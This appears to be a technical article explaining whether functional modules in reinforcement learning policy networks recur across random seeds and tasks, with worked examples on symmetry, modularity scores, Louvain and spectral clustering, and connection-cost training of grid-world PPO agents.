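# Consistency of functional modules in reinforcement learning policies across seeds and environments

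## Policies, seeds and what changes between two training runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn reward. In most current work, the agent selects its actions using a neural network, the policy network, which turns an observation of the surroundings into a probability for each available action. Training usually produces a network that works without showing how it works. Some researchers therefore look inside the network for functional modules, which are groups of neurons that do an identifiable job, such as steering left and right, somewhat independently of the rest of the network.

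A module found in one trained network may not appear in another. Retraining the same agent from a different random start changes nearly every weight, and a new task also changes the training data. How far an explanation of one agent applies to the next depends on whether the same modules reappear. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They trained agents to move around a small grid, and these agents are simple enough to reason about by hand.

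### A small agent in a grid

In the "go to key" task, the agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two keys and must reach the correct one. It observes a short list of numbers that encode each key's position relative to the agent and which key is the target. The policy network passes these numbers through two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and outputs a probability for each of four actions (left, right, up and down). The agent samples an action from these probabilities, and the environment, meaning the task world with its observations, actions and rewards, supplies the next observation. An episode ends when the agent reaches either key or has taken 100 steps. Reaching the target earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The return is the total reward from an episode, so the mean return equals the success rate.

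Soligo and colleagues trained every agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience and adjusting weights. In the grid experiments, the current policy acts in 16 copies of the environment for 128 steps each, which gives a batch of 2,048 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. If things went better after an action than the critic's estimate, the action has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more probable. The quantity that PPO maximises limits how far one batch can push the policy:

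$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $A$ for the advantage of an action, and $r$ for the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The grid experiments use $\epsilon = 0.2$, so if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.25, raising its probability above 0.30 does not increase the objective any further. The algorithm splits the batch into eight minibatches, goes through all of them 16 times, and then collects a fresh batch with the updated policy. The four million steps of the main training phase take about 1,950 batches and 250,000 weight updates. A run is the training of one agent from fresh weights to the finished policy.

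### What the seed controls

A computer's random numbers come from a generator whose whole sequence follows from one starting number, the seed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short routine that passes a single seed to the generators of Python and of two numerical libraries at once. Two runs with different seeds therefore share their code, settings and task, and differ in every random draw. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the draws by what they affect:

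- the initial weights of the network;
- the actions that the agent samples while it learns;
- chance events in the environment, such as the movement of obstacles;
- the selection of experience that goes into each minibatch.

Another source of variation, which the seed does not control, is that graphics processors can carry out many numerical operations slightly differently from one execution to the next. Software can prevent much of this, but the textbook warns that its own setting for doing so may not cover every operation, so even two runs with the same seed can diverge.

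None of this would matter much if the training data stayed put. A network that learns to classify photographs gets the same photographs whatever its current weights are. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, and the mathematics shows where that enters. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises the expected return $J$, as

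$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^{\pi},\ a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big]$$

The average runs over situations $s$ and actions $a$, and $\mu^{\pi}$ is the distribution of situations that the policy $\pi$ brings about. If the policy changes slightly, the next gradient averages over different situations. Suppose one grid agent happens to reach its first few targets by moving right and then up. The update makes "right" more probable, and the next batch contains more steps from the lower rows of the grid. Another agent, which happens to reach its first targets by moving up first, gathers more experience along the left-hand columns. Each agent then refines its behaviour on the experience its own habit produces.

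Nagarajan and colleagues call this the "cascading effect" and show that it can occur without a change of seed. They trained five networks on the Atari game Breakout with identical initial weights, identical random choices and a deterministic game, leaving only the graphics processor's small rounding differences uncontrolled. The five networks had the same experiences for tens of thousands of steps, until the rounding differences grew large enough to change an action. After 20 million steps, the standard deviation of their scores was about 12% of the mean. That figure comes from five runs of one game under deep Q-learning, an algorithm that trains on a store of up to a million past steps, so it can't be used to estimate the variation for PPO in a grid. The same mechanism does apply to PPO, whose data follow the current policy even more closely because it keeps no such store.

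A small task also limits the drift. There are at most 3,360 ways to place an agent and two keys on sixteen squares, so in four million steps both runs can meet the same situations many times. Two runs could start with different behavior and still end up with much the same competence. Their weights will almost certainly differ, and part of the reason is unrelated to learning.

### Why neuron 1 in one run is not neuron 1 in another

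Take a hidden layer of two neurons. Each neuron $j$ multiplies the input $x$ by its incoming weights $w_j$, adds a bias $b_j$, applies a fixed function $\sigma$, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights $a_j$:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\sigma(w_1\cdot x + b_1) + a_2\,\sigma(w_2\cdot x + b_2)$$

Now swap the neurons, so that every weight and bias of the first moves to the second place and vice versa:

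$$f(x) = a_2\,\sigma(w_2\cdot x + b_2) + a_1\,\sigma(w_1\cdot x + b_1)$$

Only the order of the terms in a sum has changed, so the function is the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the same identity for a hidden layer of any width and calls it permutation symmetry.

Suppose the target in the grid lies $d_x$ squares to the right of the agent and $d_y$ squares above it. Let $\sigma$ be the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. In the first network, neuron 1 takes in only $d_x$ and raises the score for "right", while neuron 2 takes in only $d_y$ and raises the score for "up", all with weights of 1. The second network is the same except that the two neurons have swapped places. For a target two squares right and one up, both networks give scores of 2 and 1. Yet wherever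 the first network has a weight of 1 the second has a 0, and vice versa, so the correlation between the two lists of weights is −1. A neuron-by-neuron comparison therefore makes two copies of the same policy look like opposites. If the two networks' weights are averaged, every weight becomes 0.5 and both scores become 1.5, so the averaged network no longer favors right over up.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orderings, or about $2.6\times10^{35}$ for 32 neurons. The grid agent has two hidden layers of this size that can be reordered independently, which gives roughly $7\times10^{70}$ arrangements of the same policy. The random initial weights determine which arrangement a run starts near, and the reward does not depend on the arrangement.

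ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, because the ReLU satisfies $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for every positive $c$. The size of a single weight therefore means little without the weights on the other side of the neuron. PPO agents have permutation symmetry whatever the function $\sigma$, but not all of them have rescaling symmetry. Schulman and colleagues used tanh in their own robot-control experiments, and tanh does not satisfy this equation.

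There may be others besides these two. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce more, but does not establish how often they occur. One simple case is a neuron whose input is negative for every observation in the task. It always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value. The same paper cites work suggesting that networks trained from different initial weights may lie close together once their neurons are reordered. If so, some of the apparent difference between runs comes only from the order of the neurons. Either way, a fair comparison has to match neurons first or compare something that does not depend on their order, such as what a group of neurons does.

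### Return, actions and internal parts

Two training runs can match in the return they earn, the actions they take, or the internal parts that produce those actions. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) draws a related distinction for classifiers between functional similarity, which concerns outputs, and representational similarity, which concerns internal activations. In reinforcement learning, return has to be compared separately from actions because many different courses of action can earn the same return.

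Three invented agents show how policies can match at one level and differ at another. Targets are either above and to the right of the agent or straight along one axis, and each agent takes the action with the highest score.

| Agent | Hidden neurons | Score for "right" | Score for "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $h_1=\sigma(d_x)$, $h_2=\sigma(d_y)$ | $10h_1$ | $h_2$ |
| B | $h_1=\sigma(d_x)$, $h_2=\sigma(d_y)$ | $h_1$ | $10h_2$ |
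| C | $h_1=\sigma(d_x+d_y)$, $h_2=\sigma(d_x-d_y)$, $h_3=\sigma(d_y-d_x)$ | $5(h_1+h_2-h_3)$ | $0.5(h_1-h_2+h_3)$ |

To reach a target two squares right and two up, A goes right, right, up, up, while B goes up, up, right, right. Both arrive in four steps and earn a return of 1, but before the target they share only the starting square, where they choose different actions. When the target is in the top right corner of the grid, they disagree on nine of the fifteen other squares and agree only on the six where just one direction leads toward the target. The return does not reflect these differences. An agent that wandered for ninety steps before heading to the target would also earn 1, because the task gives no extra reward for speed.

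However, A and B have the same internal parts. Each has one neuron for horizontal steering and one for vertical steering, and the two agents differ only in which neuron has more influence on the agent's actions. So two agents can act differently even when they have the same parts.

For any target in this set, C's scores are $10d_x$ and $d_y$, the same as A's, so the two agents take the same action on every square. But each neuron in C receives both distances and contributes to both scores. Silencing the first neuron in A removes the score for "right" and leaves the score for "up" unchanged, whereas silencing any neuron in C changes both. Reordering or rescaling the neurons cannot turn A into C. An explanation of A in terms of horizontal and vertical steering would therefore predict C's behaviour perfectly but describe its workings wrongly.

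Invented agents prove only that such cases can exist. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for trained networks that act identically but differ internally. They computed an optimal policy for a task, recorded its action in every situation, and trained several networks with different seeds to imitate it. They then used a formal verification tool to construct all the situations each network could reach and the transitions between them, and picked out networks with provably identical behaviour. Some of those networks still differed in which input features most affected their output. This evidence is limited because the networks learned by imitation from one fixed dataset, so the cascade of self-generated data played no part. Different rankings of input features also don't establish that the networks have different modules.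 Gross and colleagues add that when several policies are optimal for a task, they typically take different actions or visit different situations, as A and B do.

Theoretical work also suggests that solving a task may leave a network's internal parts undetermined, although an extra demand on the weights narrows the choice. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that two networks can compute similar functions with dissimilar representations, or dissimilar functions with similar representations. But when they required a network to tolerate noise in its weights, it had to use representations specific to the task.

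Even showing that two training runs reach the same return takes some care. *Let's Play Again* (2019) found that the same trained Atari agent gets different scores when researchers evaluate it repeatedly. In the grid, a success rate of 90% measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of three percentage points, which falls to 0.3 percentage points over 10,000 episodes.

For two runs that differ only in their seed and both succeed at the task, the question about modules is whether one can divide each network into groups of neurons and pair the groups across the networks so that paired groups do the same job. The answer should not depend on how the neurons are numbered or on the scale of individual weights, and paired groups can differ in size. Such a pairing exists for A and B, although they take different routes, but not for A and C, although their routes are identical. Runs in different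 environments need a looser pairing because the inputs and actions can also change. One of the tasks that Soligo and colleagues used adds a third dimension to the grid, with forward and backward moves. A group that steers up and down in the flat grid could have a counterpart in that task, but a group that steers forward and backward could not have one in the flat grid.

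## What a functional module is and how one is found

Before researchers can pair modules across two training runs, they have to find the modules in each run. The weights are the easiest place to look because researchers can read them without running the agent. But explaining the agent requires knowing what a group of neurons does, and the weights are only indirect evidence of that.

### Structure and function

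A functional module is a group of neurons that share a function, while a structural module is a group of neurons with stronger weights to each other than to the rest of the network. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity structurally, by patterns of connection. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a system specialised to some degree if a function consistently uses only one part of it, and says the system might count as modular if the specialisation is very pronounced. Neither definition sets a threshold, so both kinds of modularity come in degrees.

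The standard test for functional modules comes from neuroscience. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes it as a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. For the grid agent, silencing one group of neurons would impair left-right steering but not up-down steering, and silencing another group would do the opposite. Only one of these effects would be much weaker evidence, because if left-right steering happened to be more fragile, damage almost anywhere in the network might impair it first.

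A network can have structural modules that are not functional ones. One example is a network that contains two complete copies of a trained policy, with no links between the copies' hidden neurons, and adds up their scores for each action. The hidden neurons form two separate groups, but both groups do the same job. If the agent always takes the action with the highest score, removing either copy does not change the agent's behaviour.

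*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) covers less extreme cases by varying the structural modularity of a hand-crafted network. Three different measures of functional specialisation all rose with structural modularity. However, only very high structural modularity, with very sparse links between the sub-networks, ensured functional modularity. A network could have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity. The threshold may well differ in other networks, but this example shows that functional modularity cannot be inferred from moderate structural modularity.

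Functional modules can also exist without structural ones. Suppose two vertical-steering neurons always have the same activation, and a horizontal-steering neuron receives one with a weight of +5 and the other with a weight of −5. The two contributions cancel, so silencing the whole vertical group has no effect on horizontal steering, even though the absolute weights between the groups sum to 10. A training penalty on weights, such as the connection cost that Soligo and colleagues used, would tend to remove these links because they increase the penalty without affecting the output. Ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to remove them.

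### Scoring a division of the network

To search for structural modules, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the neurons and whose link strengths are the absolute sizes of the weights. Signals in a policy network travel in one direction only, but most researchers ignore the direction to keep the problem manageable, as *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* notes. A partition assigns every neuron to exactly one module. The usual score for a partition is the modularity $Q$:

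$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{D_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the total weight of all links, $L_c$ is the weight of the links inside module $c$, and $D_c$ is each neuron's total link weight, summed over the neurons in the module. The first term is the share of all weight that lies inside the module, and the second is the share expected if every neuron kept its total weight but linked to partners at random. $Q$ is therefore high when the modules contain more weight than expected by chance.

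Isolation, a simpler score, is the fraction of a module's total link weight that lies inside the module. It equals $L_c/(L_c+B_c)$, where $L_c$ is the weight of the links within the module and $B_c$ is the weight of the links that cross its boundary.

Take four neurons, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. A link of weight 4 joins $a$ to $b$, another of weight 4 joins $c$ to $d$, and a cross link of weight 1 joins $b$ to $c$. The total weight is 9. The weights touching $a$ and $b$ are 4 and 5, so $D$ is 9 for the module $\{a,b\}$, and by symmetry it is also 9 for $\{c,d\}$. This gives

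$$Q = 2\left[\frac{4}{9} - \left(\frac{9}{18}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.39$$

and each module has an isolation of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. Other partitions of the same four neurons score as follows.

| Partition | $Q$ | Mean isolation |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b\}$, $\{c,d\}$ | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| All four together | 0 | 1 |
| Each neuron alone | −0.25 | 0 |
| $\{a,d\}$, $\{b,c\}$ | −0.40 | 0.06 |

A search that maximised isolation alone would always put all the neurons in one module, because then no weight could leave it. $Q$ avoids this problem because it is always zero when there is only one module.

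### The Louvain algorithm and layered networks

Four neurons have only 15 possible partitions, so one can score them all, but the grid agent's 64 hidden neurons have far too many. The Louvain algorithm is a fast search that raises $Q$ step by step. It starts with every neuron in a module of its own and then alternates between two phases, which *Quantum Community Detection for Data Analysis* (2026) sets out:

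1. Visit each neuron in turn, work out how $Q$ would change if the neuron moved into each neighbouring module, and make the move with the largest gain, if there is one. Repeat until no single move raises $Q$.
2. Shrink each module to a single node, add up the links between modules, and return to the first phase with this smaller graph.

In the four-neuron example, moving $a$ into $b$'s module raises $Q$ by $4/9 - 2\cdot4\cdot5/18^2 \approx 0.32$, and moving $c$ into $d$'s module raises it by the same amount. Together, these moves raise $Q$ from −0.25 to 0.39. The second phase shrinks each pair to one node. Merging these two nodes would lower $Q$ to 0, so the algorithm stops.

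Louvain's search is greedy and partly random, so it can return different partitions of the same network. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) deals with this by running Louvain 100 times on one graph, counting how often each pair of nodes lands in the same module, and clustering the nodes by those counts. Anyone comparing two trained policies needs a similar safeguard, because a difference that comes from the search could otherwise look like a difference between the policies. Louvain can also return a module whose parts have no links to each other. The Leiden algorithm, a later refinement, rules this out.

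Splitting a layered network can give a positive $Q$ even when the network has no real modules, and repeating the search does not fix this. Each layer of a policy network links only to the next one, but the random baseline in $Q$ ignores this and includes some expected weight between every two neurons, even two in the same layer, which can never have a direct link. Suppose a network has four layers of equal width, and every neuron links to every neuron in the next layer with the same weight. This network has no modules in any useful sense, but cutting it between the second and third layers gives a $Q$ of about 0.17, compared with 0 for leaving it whole.

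Cuts like this can also break up real modules. For example, a policy might have two separate chains of four neurons, one for horizontal and one for vertical steering, with weights of 3, 1 and 3 along each chain. $Q$ is 0.5 if each chain is a module, but rises to 0.61 if both chains are cut in the middle. Louvain therefore returns four half-chains, none of which can steer by itself.

With ReLU neurons, the result can change even when the policy does not. If we divide the incoming weight and bias of the second neuron in each chain by 3 and multiply its outgoing weight by 3, the weights along each chain become 1, 3 and 3. The network still computes the same function because of the rescaling symmetry, but the two whole chains now have the highest $Q$, at 0.5. A penalty on the size of weights reduces this freedom to rescale, since one scaling of each neuron has a smaller penalty than the others.

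Input features also cause difficulty, because several modules may need the same one. In the grid task, both horizontal and vertical steering depend on which key is the target. Suppose this feature connects with weight 3 to two hidden neurons, one for horizontal steering and one for vertical, and each hidden neuron connects with weight 2 to its own output. Without the feature, the two hidden-output pairs are entirely separate and $Q$ is 0.5. With the feature, the best partition groups it with one of the pairs, $Q$ falls to about 0.16, and the isolation of the other pair drops from 1 to 0.4, although each pair still does a separate job.

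### Adding evidence from activations

Soligo and colleagues extended the Louvain algorithm to deal with these two problems. Their version has three steps:

1. Leave out the input features and partition the other neurons with the standard algorithm.
2. Assign each input feature to one of the resulting modules.
3. Merge modules as long as merging raises the sum of isolation and correlation alignment.

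Correlation alignment measures how well the partition from the weights agrees with a second partition of the same network, based on activations. The second partition groups neurons whose activations vary together across many observations, whatever their weights. The two half-chains of a steering module are only weakly linked, but their activations rise and fall together, so merging them improves the agreement.

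The measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of neurons. Let $n$ be the number of neurons and $n_{ij}$ the number that are in both module $i$ of the first partition and module $j$ of the second. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of those modules. The standard formula is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac12\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E},\qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

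The sum over $n_{ij}$ counts the pairs that both partitions place in the same module, and $E$ is the number of such pairs expected by chance, given the module sizes. Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average. The score does not depend on how the modules are labeled.

In the earlier example of two chains with weights 3, 1 and 3, the activations might group each chain's four neurons together. If isolation is then averaged over the modules, the merging step goes as follows.

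| Partition | Mean isolation | Correlation alignment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four half-chains | 0.75 | 0.36 | 1.11 |
| One whole chain and two halves | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.53 |
| Two whole chains | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All eight neurons together | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The procedure repairs both chains and then stops. Merging the two chains lowers correlation alignment from 1 to 0 but leaves isolation at 1, so isolation could not have stopped the procedure.

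The extended version uses correlation alignment to decide which modules to merge, so a high correlation alignment score is not independent evidence that its modules are right. Merging also cannot move a single neuron between modules, so a neuron misplaced in the first step stays with the wrong group.

High alignment does not establish what a module does. If a task's targets always lay on a diagonal, the horizontal and vertical distances would grow together, and so would the activations of the neurons that track them, even if those neurons served separate functions. Soligo and colleagues therefore also tested function directly, by changing the weights of individual modules and observing how the agent's behaviour changed.

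### Spectral clustering

Spectral methods find groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix instead of moving neurons one at a time. The matrix is often the random-walk Laplacian, $I - D^{-1}W$, where $W$ contains the link weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the total link weight at each neuron. A small eigenvalue corresponds to a division of the graph that cuts little weight. The first version of the grid study used spectral analysis alongside Louvain.

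For the four-neuron graph, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The large gap after the second indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.2 is proportional to $(1,\ 0.8,\ -0.8,\ -1)$, so its signs separate $\{a,b\}$ from $\{c,d\}$. In larger networks, researchers usually take several eigenvectors, use them as coordinates for the neurons, and group neurons that lie close together.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied spectral clustering to the weight graphs of trained networks. They found that these were typically easier to divide into groups than randomly initialised networks, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights. These comparisons are necessary because a network with no modules can still get a positive score, as the uniform four-layer network does.

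*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses the method differently, analysing one layer at a time and grouping neurons that draw on similar inputs. Two neurons can then be in the same group without being connected, which removes one of Louvain's difficulties. However, grouping each layer separately does not establish which group in one layer continues a group in the next.

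Spectral clustering also needs a number of groups, which the researcher either fixes in advance or infers from the gap between eigenvalues. Louvain determines the number during clustering. This difference affects comparisons between runs, because fixing the number at two gives every run two modules, whether or not the network divides naturally that way. If the algorithm determines the number, a small difference in weights can produce two modules in one run and three in another.

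### Modules that are not sets of neurons

All these methods assume that a module is a set of neurons. Saha and colleagues tested this assumption by looking for separate functions at three levels:

- Unit-level modularity means that the two functions use different neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity means that a rotation of the activations separates the functions, so each function has its own set of directions, and every neuron may contribute to both.
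- Linear modularity means that a more general invertible map separates them. This map can also stretch and skew the activations, within a limit.

Each level includes the one before it. To test a division, the researchers apply the map to the activations, set the coordinates for one function to zero, and map the result back into the network.

Agent C in the earlier comparison of three invented agents shows why the level matters. Its three neurons each contribute to the scores for both "right" and "up", so it has no unit-level modules. But the combination $z_1 = h_1+h_2-h_3$ sets the score for "right", and $z_2 = h_1-h_2+h_3$ sets the score for "up". For a target two squares right and one up, the activations are $(3, 1, 0)$ and the scores are 20 and 1. Setting $z_1$ to zero in the coordinates $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3 = h_2+h_3$, then mapping back, changes the activations to $(1, 0, 1)$ and the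 scores to 0 and 1. The intervention therefore removes horizontal steering and spares vertical steering. A rotation could not separate $z_1$ and $z_2$ perfectly, because their directions are not at right angles. Agents A and C therefore have matching directions but no matching groups of neurons.

Saha and colleagues looked for the same thing in recurrent networks, which carry their activations forward from one time step to the next. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They scored each division with a double dissociation index, which takes the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy, subtracts the larger of the two unintended drops, and sets negative results to zero. A perfect double dissociation scores 1.

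The results depended on the function each neuron applies to its input. The table gives the index for the two tasks just described. Softplus is a smooth approximation of the ReLU, and tanh levels off for large positive and negative inputs.

| Level of division | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

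A search for better groups of neurons in the tanh network reached only 0.08. Interventions on directions could still disrupt either task with much less damage to the other, so a search limited to sets of neurons would have missed this network's modules.

Another experiment used ten tanh networks, trained with different seeds to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Neither groups of neurons nor rotations separated the two judgements. A general linear map with 15 dimensions for each judgement gave an average index of 0.28. Removing the motion directions cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. Each network had its own map, so the result does not show that the directions correspond across seeds.

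A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have, so several controls test for this. Across the ten networks in the control experiment, the learned maps averaged an index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets. Maps also found little separation between tasks that share much of their computation, with an index of at most about 0.05 even at the best setting.

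In the same experiment, one direction in the network's activations predicted the strength of the motion evidence well, and another did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. So a direction can contain information about a variable even when the network does not depend on that direction to make its choice.

Evidence from vision and language models supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Saha and colleagues separated the content of an image from its artistic style, and the meaning of a sentence from its grammar. General linear maps worked far better than groups of neurons for both. In one vision model, images of the same style were about 16 times as common among an image's nearest neighbours in the style directions as in the content directions. When the division used single neurons, they were 1.1 times as common. Saha and colleagues measured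 which images or sentences lay close together after the mapping, but did not remove the directions and check what the models could still do.

None of these networks is a reinforcement learning policy. The recurrent networks learned from examples with known correct outputs, and the vision and language models had been trained before the study began. The method also requires a researcher to name two functions and supply data that distinguish them, whereas Louvain can find a group whose function nobody guessed in advance.

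The choice of layer would matter when applying the method to a policy network. In the last hidden layer, each action's score is a weighted sum of the activations. With 32 neurons and four actions, some invertible map will almost always separate the left-right scores from the up-down scores, even if the network computed them together in earlier layers. A separation in an earlier layer would be more informative, since later neurons could still mix the two functions. The limit on stretching also matters, because a map that must stretch the activations enormously is poor evidence of a module.

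Sets of neurons are a reasonable place to start looking for modules in the grid policies, because the connection cost applies to individual weights. Rotating a layer's activations would usually spread a few strong weights over many neurons and raise the cost, so training under this penalty favours functions that line up with neurons. Ordinary policies are trained without the penalty, and many use tanh, as the robot-control policies of Schulman and colleagues did. If Louvain finds no modules in such a policy, its functions may still occupy separate directions in activation space.

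## Training that makes modules appear

Ordinary PPO does little to remove links between groups of neurons. To discourage these links, Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position and added a penalty to the training objective that increased with the size of each weight and the distance between the neurons it connected. They also moved neurons during training to shorten the important connections, and later deleted the weights that had become negligible.

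### The price of a connection

The neurons of each layer sit on a line of length 1, evenly spaced, and neighbouring layers lie one unit apart. Neuron $i$ in a layer of 32 has the horizontal position $i/32$, so the distance between two neurons in neighbouring layers is at least 1 and at most about $\sqrt2$. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the grid study, multiplied the size of each weight $w$ by the distance $d$ that it spans and added up the results:

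$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc}\sum d\,|w|$$

The factor $\lambda_{cc}$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all distances were equal, this would be the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights. An L1 penalty reduces the total weight but does not favour any particular arrangement of it.

For example, two weights of size 1 might both start at neuron 1 of the first hidden layer. One leads to neuron 1 of the second layer, at a distance of 1, and the other leads to neuron 25, at a distance of $\sqrt{1+0.75^2} = 1.25$. Their penalties before multiplication by $\lambda_{cc}$ are 1 and 1.25, so the longer weight's penalty is only 25% higher.

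The final version of the study made distance matter more by subtracting a constant $d_s = 0.95$, and it replaced the absolute weight with a logarithm. Applied to the formula above, these changes give

$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc}\sum (d-d_s)\,\log(1+|w|)$$

The penalty is now $0.05\times\log 2 \approx 0.035$ for the short weight and $0.30\times\log 2 \approx 0.208$ for the long one, six times as much. The penalty for a weight to neuron 2, right beside the nearest partner, is only 1% higher than for the short one. A neuron can therefore connect to a small neighbourhood with little penalty, but not to the far side of the next layer.

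The distance formula in the paper has a plus sign, which appears to be a misprint. The appendix says that distances range from 1 to $\sqrt2$ and that a weight between two vertically aligned neurons has no penalty when $d_s = 1$, which is only possible if $d_s$ is subtracted. The trained networks also fit a minus sign, because lowering $d_s$ produced more long connections. With a plus sign, lowering $d_s$ would have penalized long connections relatively more. This correction is based on the appendix and the trained networks, not on the training code.

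### Why a logarithm

Suppose a network can perform the same task with either two weights of 1 or one weight of 2. If we ignore distance, three common penalties rank these options differently.

| Penalty | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (root of the summed squares) | 1.41 | 2 |
| L1 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 1.39 | 1.10 |

The L2 penalty is lower for the even split, the L1 penalty is the same for both networks, and the logarithmic penalty is lower for the network with fewer weights. L1 and the logarithm differ because the L1 penalty has the same slope for every nonzero weight, whereas $\log(1+|w|)$ has a slope of $1/(1+|w|)$, which is almost 1 for a weight near zero but only 0.25 for a weight of 3. The logarithmic penalty therefore pushes a weight of 3 toward zero only about a quarter as hard as a weight near zero, so a researcher can raise $\lambda_{cc}$ far enough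 to remove small, useless weights without shrinking large, useful ones too much.

The logarithm's advantage over L1 depends on the scale of the weights. For weights well below 1, its slope is nearly constant, so it behaves much like L1. Still, Soligo and colleagues found that in the grid, agents trained with the logarithm had more isolated modules and higher correlation alignment for a given return than agents trained with L1.

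### Moving the neurons

Gradient descent changes weights but not the positions of neurons. If a strong, useful weight joins two distant neurons, gradient descent could only shorten the connection by strengthening a replacement between closer neurons while weakening the original, which might lower the return during the transition. Swapping the positions of two neurons in the same layer avoids this.

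Every second update, the procedure sums the absolute incoming and outgoing weights of each hidden neuron and picks the ten neurons with the highest totals in each layer. For each of these, it computes what the connection cost would be after a swap with each of the other 31 neurons in the layer, and makes the best swap if this lowers the cost. This takes about 310 comparisons per layer, far fewer than a search through all possible orderings would need.

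Swapping neurons leaves the policy unchanged because of permutation symmetry, but it changes the connection penalty, so the order of the neurons is no longer arbitrary. A mirror image of the whole layout has almost the same penalty, however, so the horizontal module could end up on the left in one run and on the right in another.

### Phasing the penalty in and out

The agents train with ordinary PPO for the first 20% of training. The penalty then grows linearly until the 30% mark and stays at full strength. If these percentages refer to the four million steps of the main phase, the penalty starts after 800,000 steps. By then the agents already have working policies, so the penalty reorganises those policies instead of shaping new ones from scratch.

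Pruning then sets every weight below 1% of the largest weight in its layer to zero, and removes every hidden neuron whose total weight is below 1% of the largest total in its layer. The remaining weights train further with no penalty, while the deleted ones stay at zero. The paper gives the length of this last phase as two million steps, a third of the total, in its main text, but as 20% in the appendix.

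Fine-tuning raised returns, left isolation intact and slightly increased correlation alignment. The modules survive training without the penalty only when the connections between them have been deleted and can't grow back. In the comparison runs without pruning, Soligo and colleagues kept the penalty on during fine-tuning, because otherwise every weight in the network could grow again and degrade the modules.

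The connection cost and the swaps together lengthened training by 17%, mostly because of the connection cost.

### Which parts of the procedure matter

Soligo and colleagues trained agents with and without distance weighting, and with and without relocation, across a range of penalty strengths. They compared agents with similar returns, which matters because a stronger penalty, whatever its form, increases isolation and lowers the return.

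Any penalty on the weights made modules much more isolated. Distance weighting and relocation each increased isolation further, but by less as the penalty grew stronger. A strong enough penalty leaves so few weights that the surviving pathways separate regardless of where the neurons are.

Distance weighting raised correlation alignment, and the gain grew with the strength of the penalty, but relocation did not. For a given return, distance weighting alone left more weights in the network, and relocation offset this, especially when the penalty was strong. Soligo and colleagues suggest that relocation lets an important but initially long connection survive, so the network can use fewer of the less important ones.

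The experiments with $d_s$ show why researchers need to measure both isolation and correlation alignment. At $d_s = 1$, vertical connections carry no penalty, and the networks kept many of them. Their modules had high isolation, but their correlation alignment never exceeded 0.3 and did not rise steadily with the penalty. An unpenalized connection can persist even if it does nothing useful, so these networks probably had tidy columns of weights that did not correspond to shared functions.

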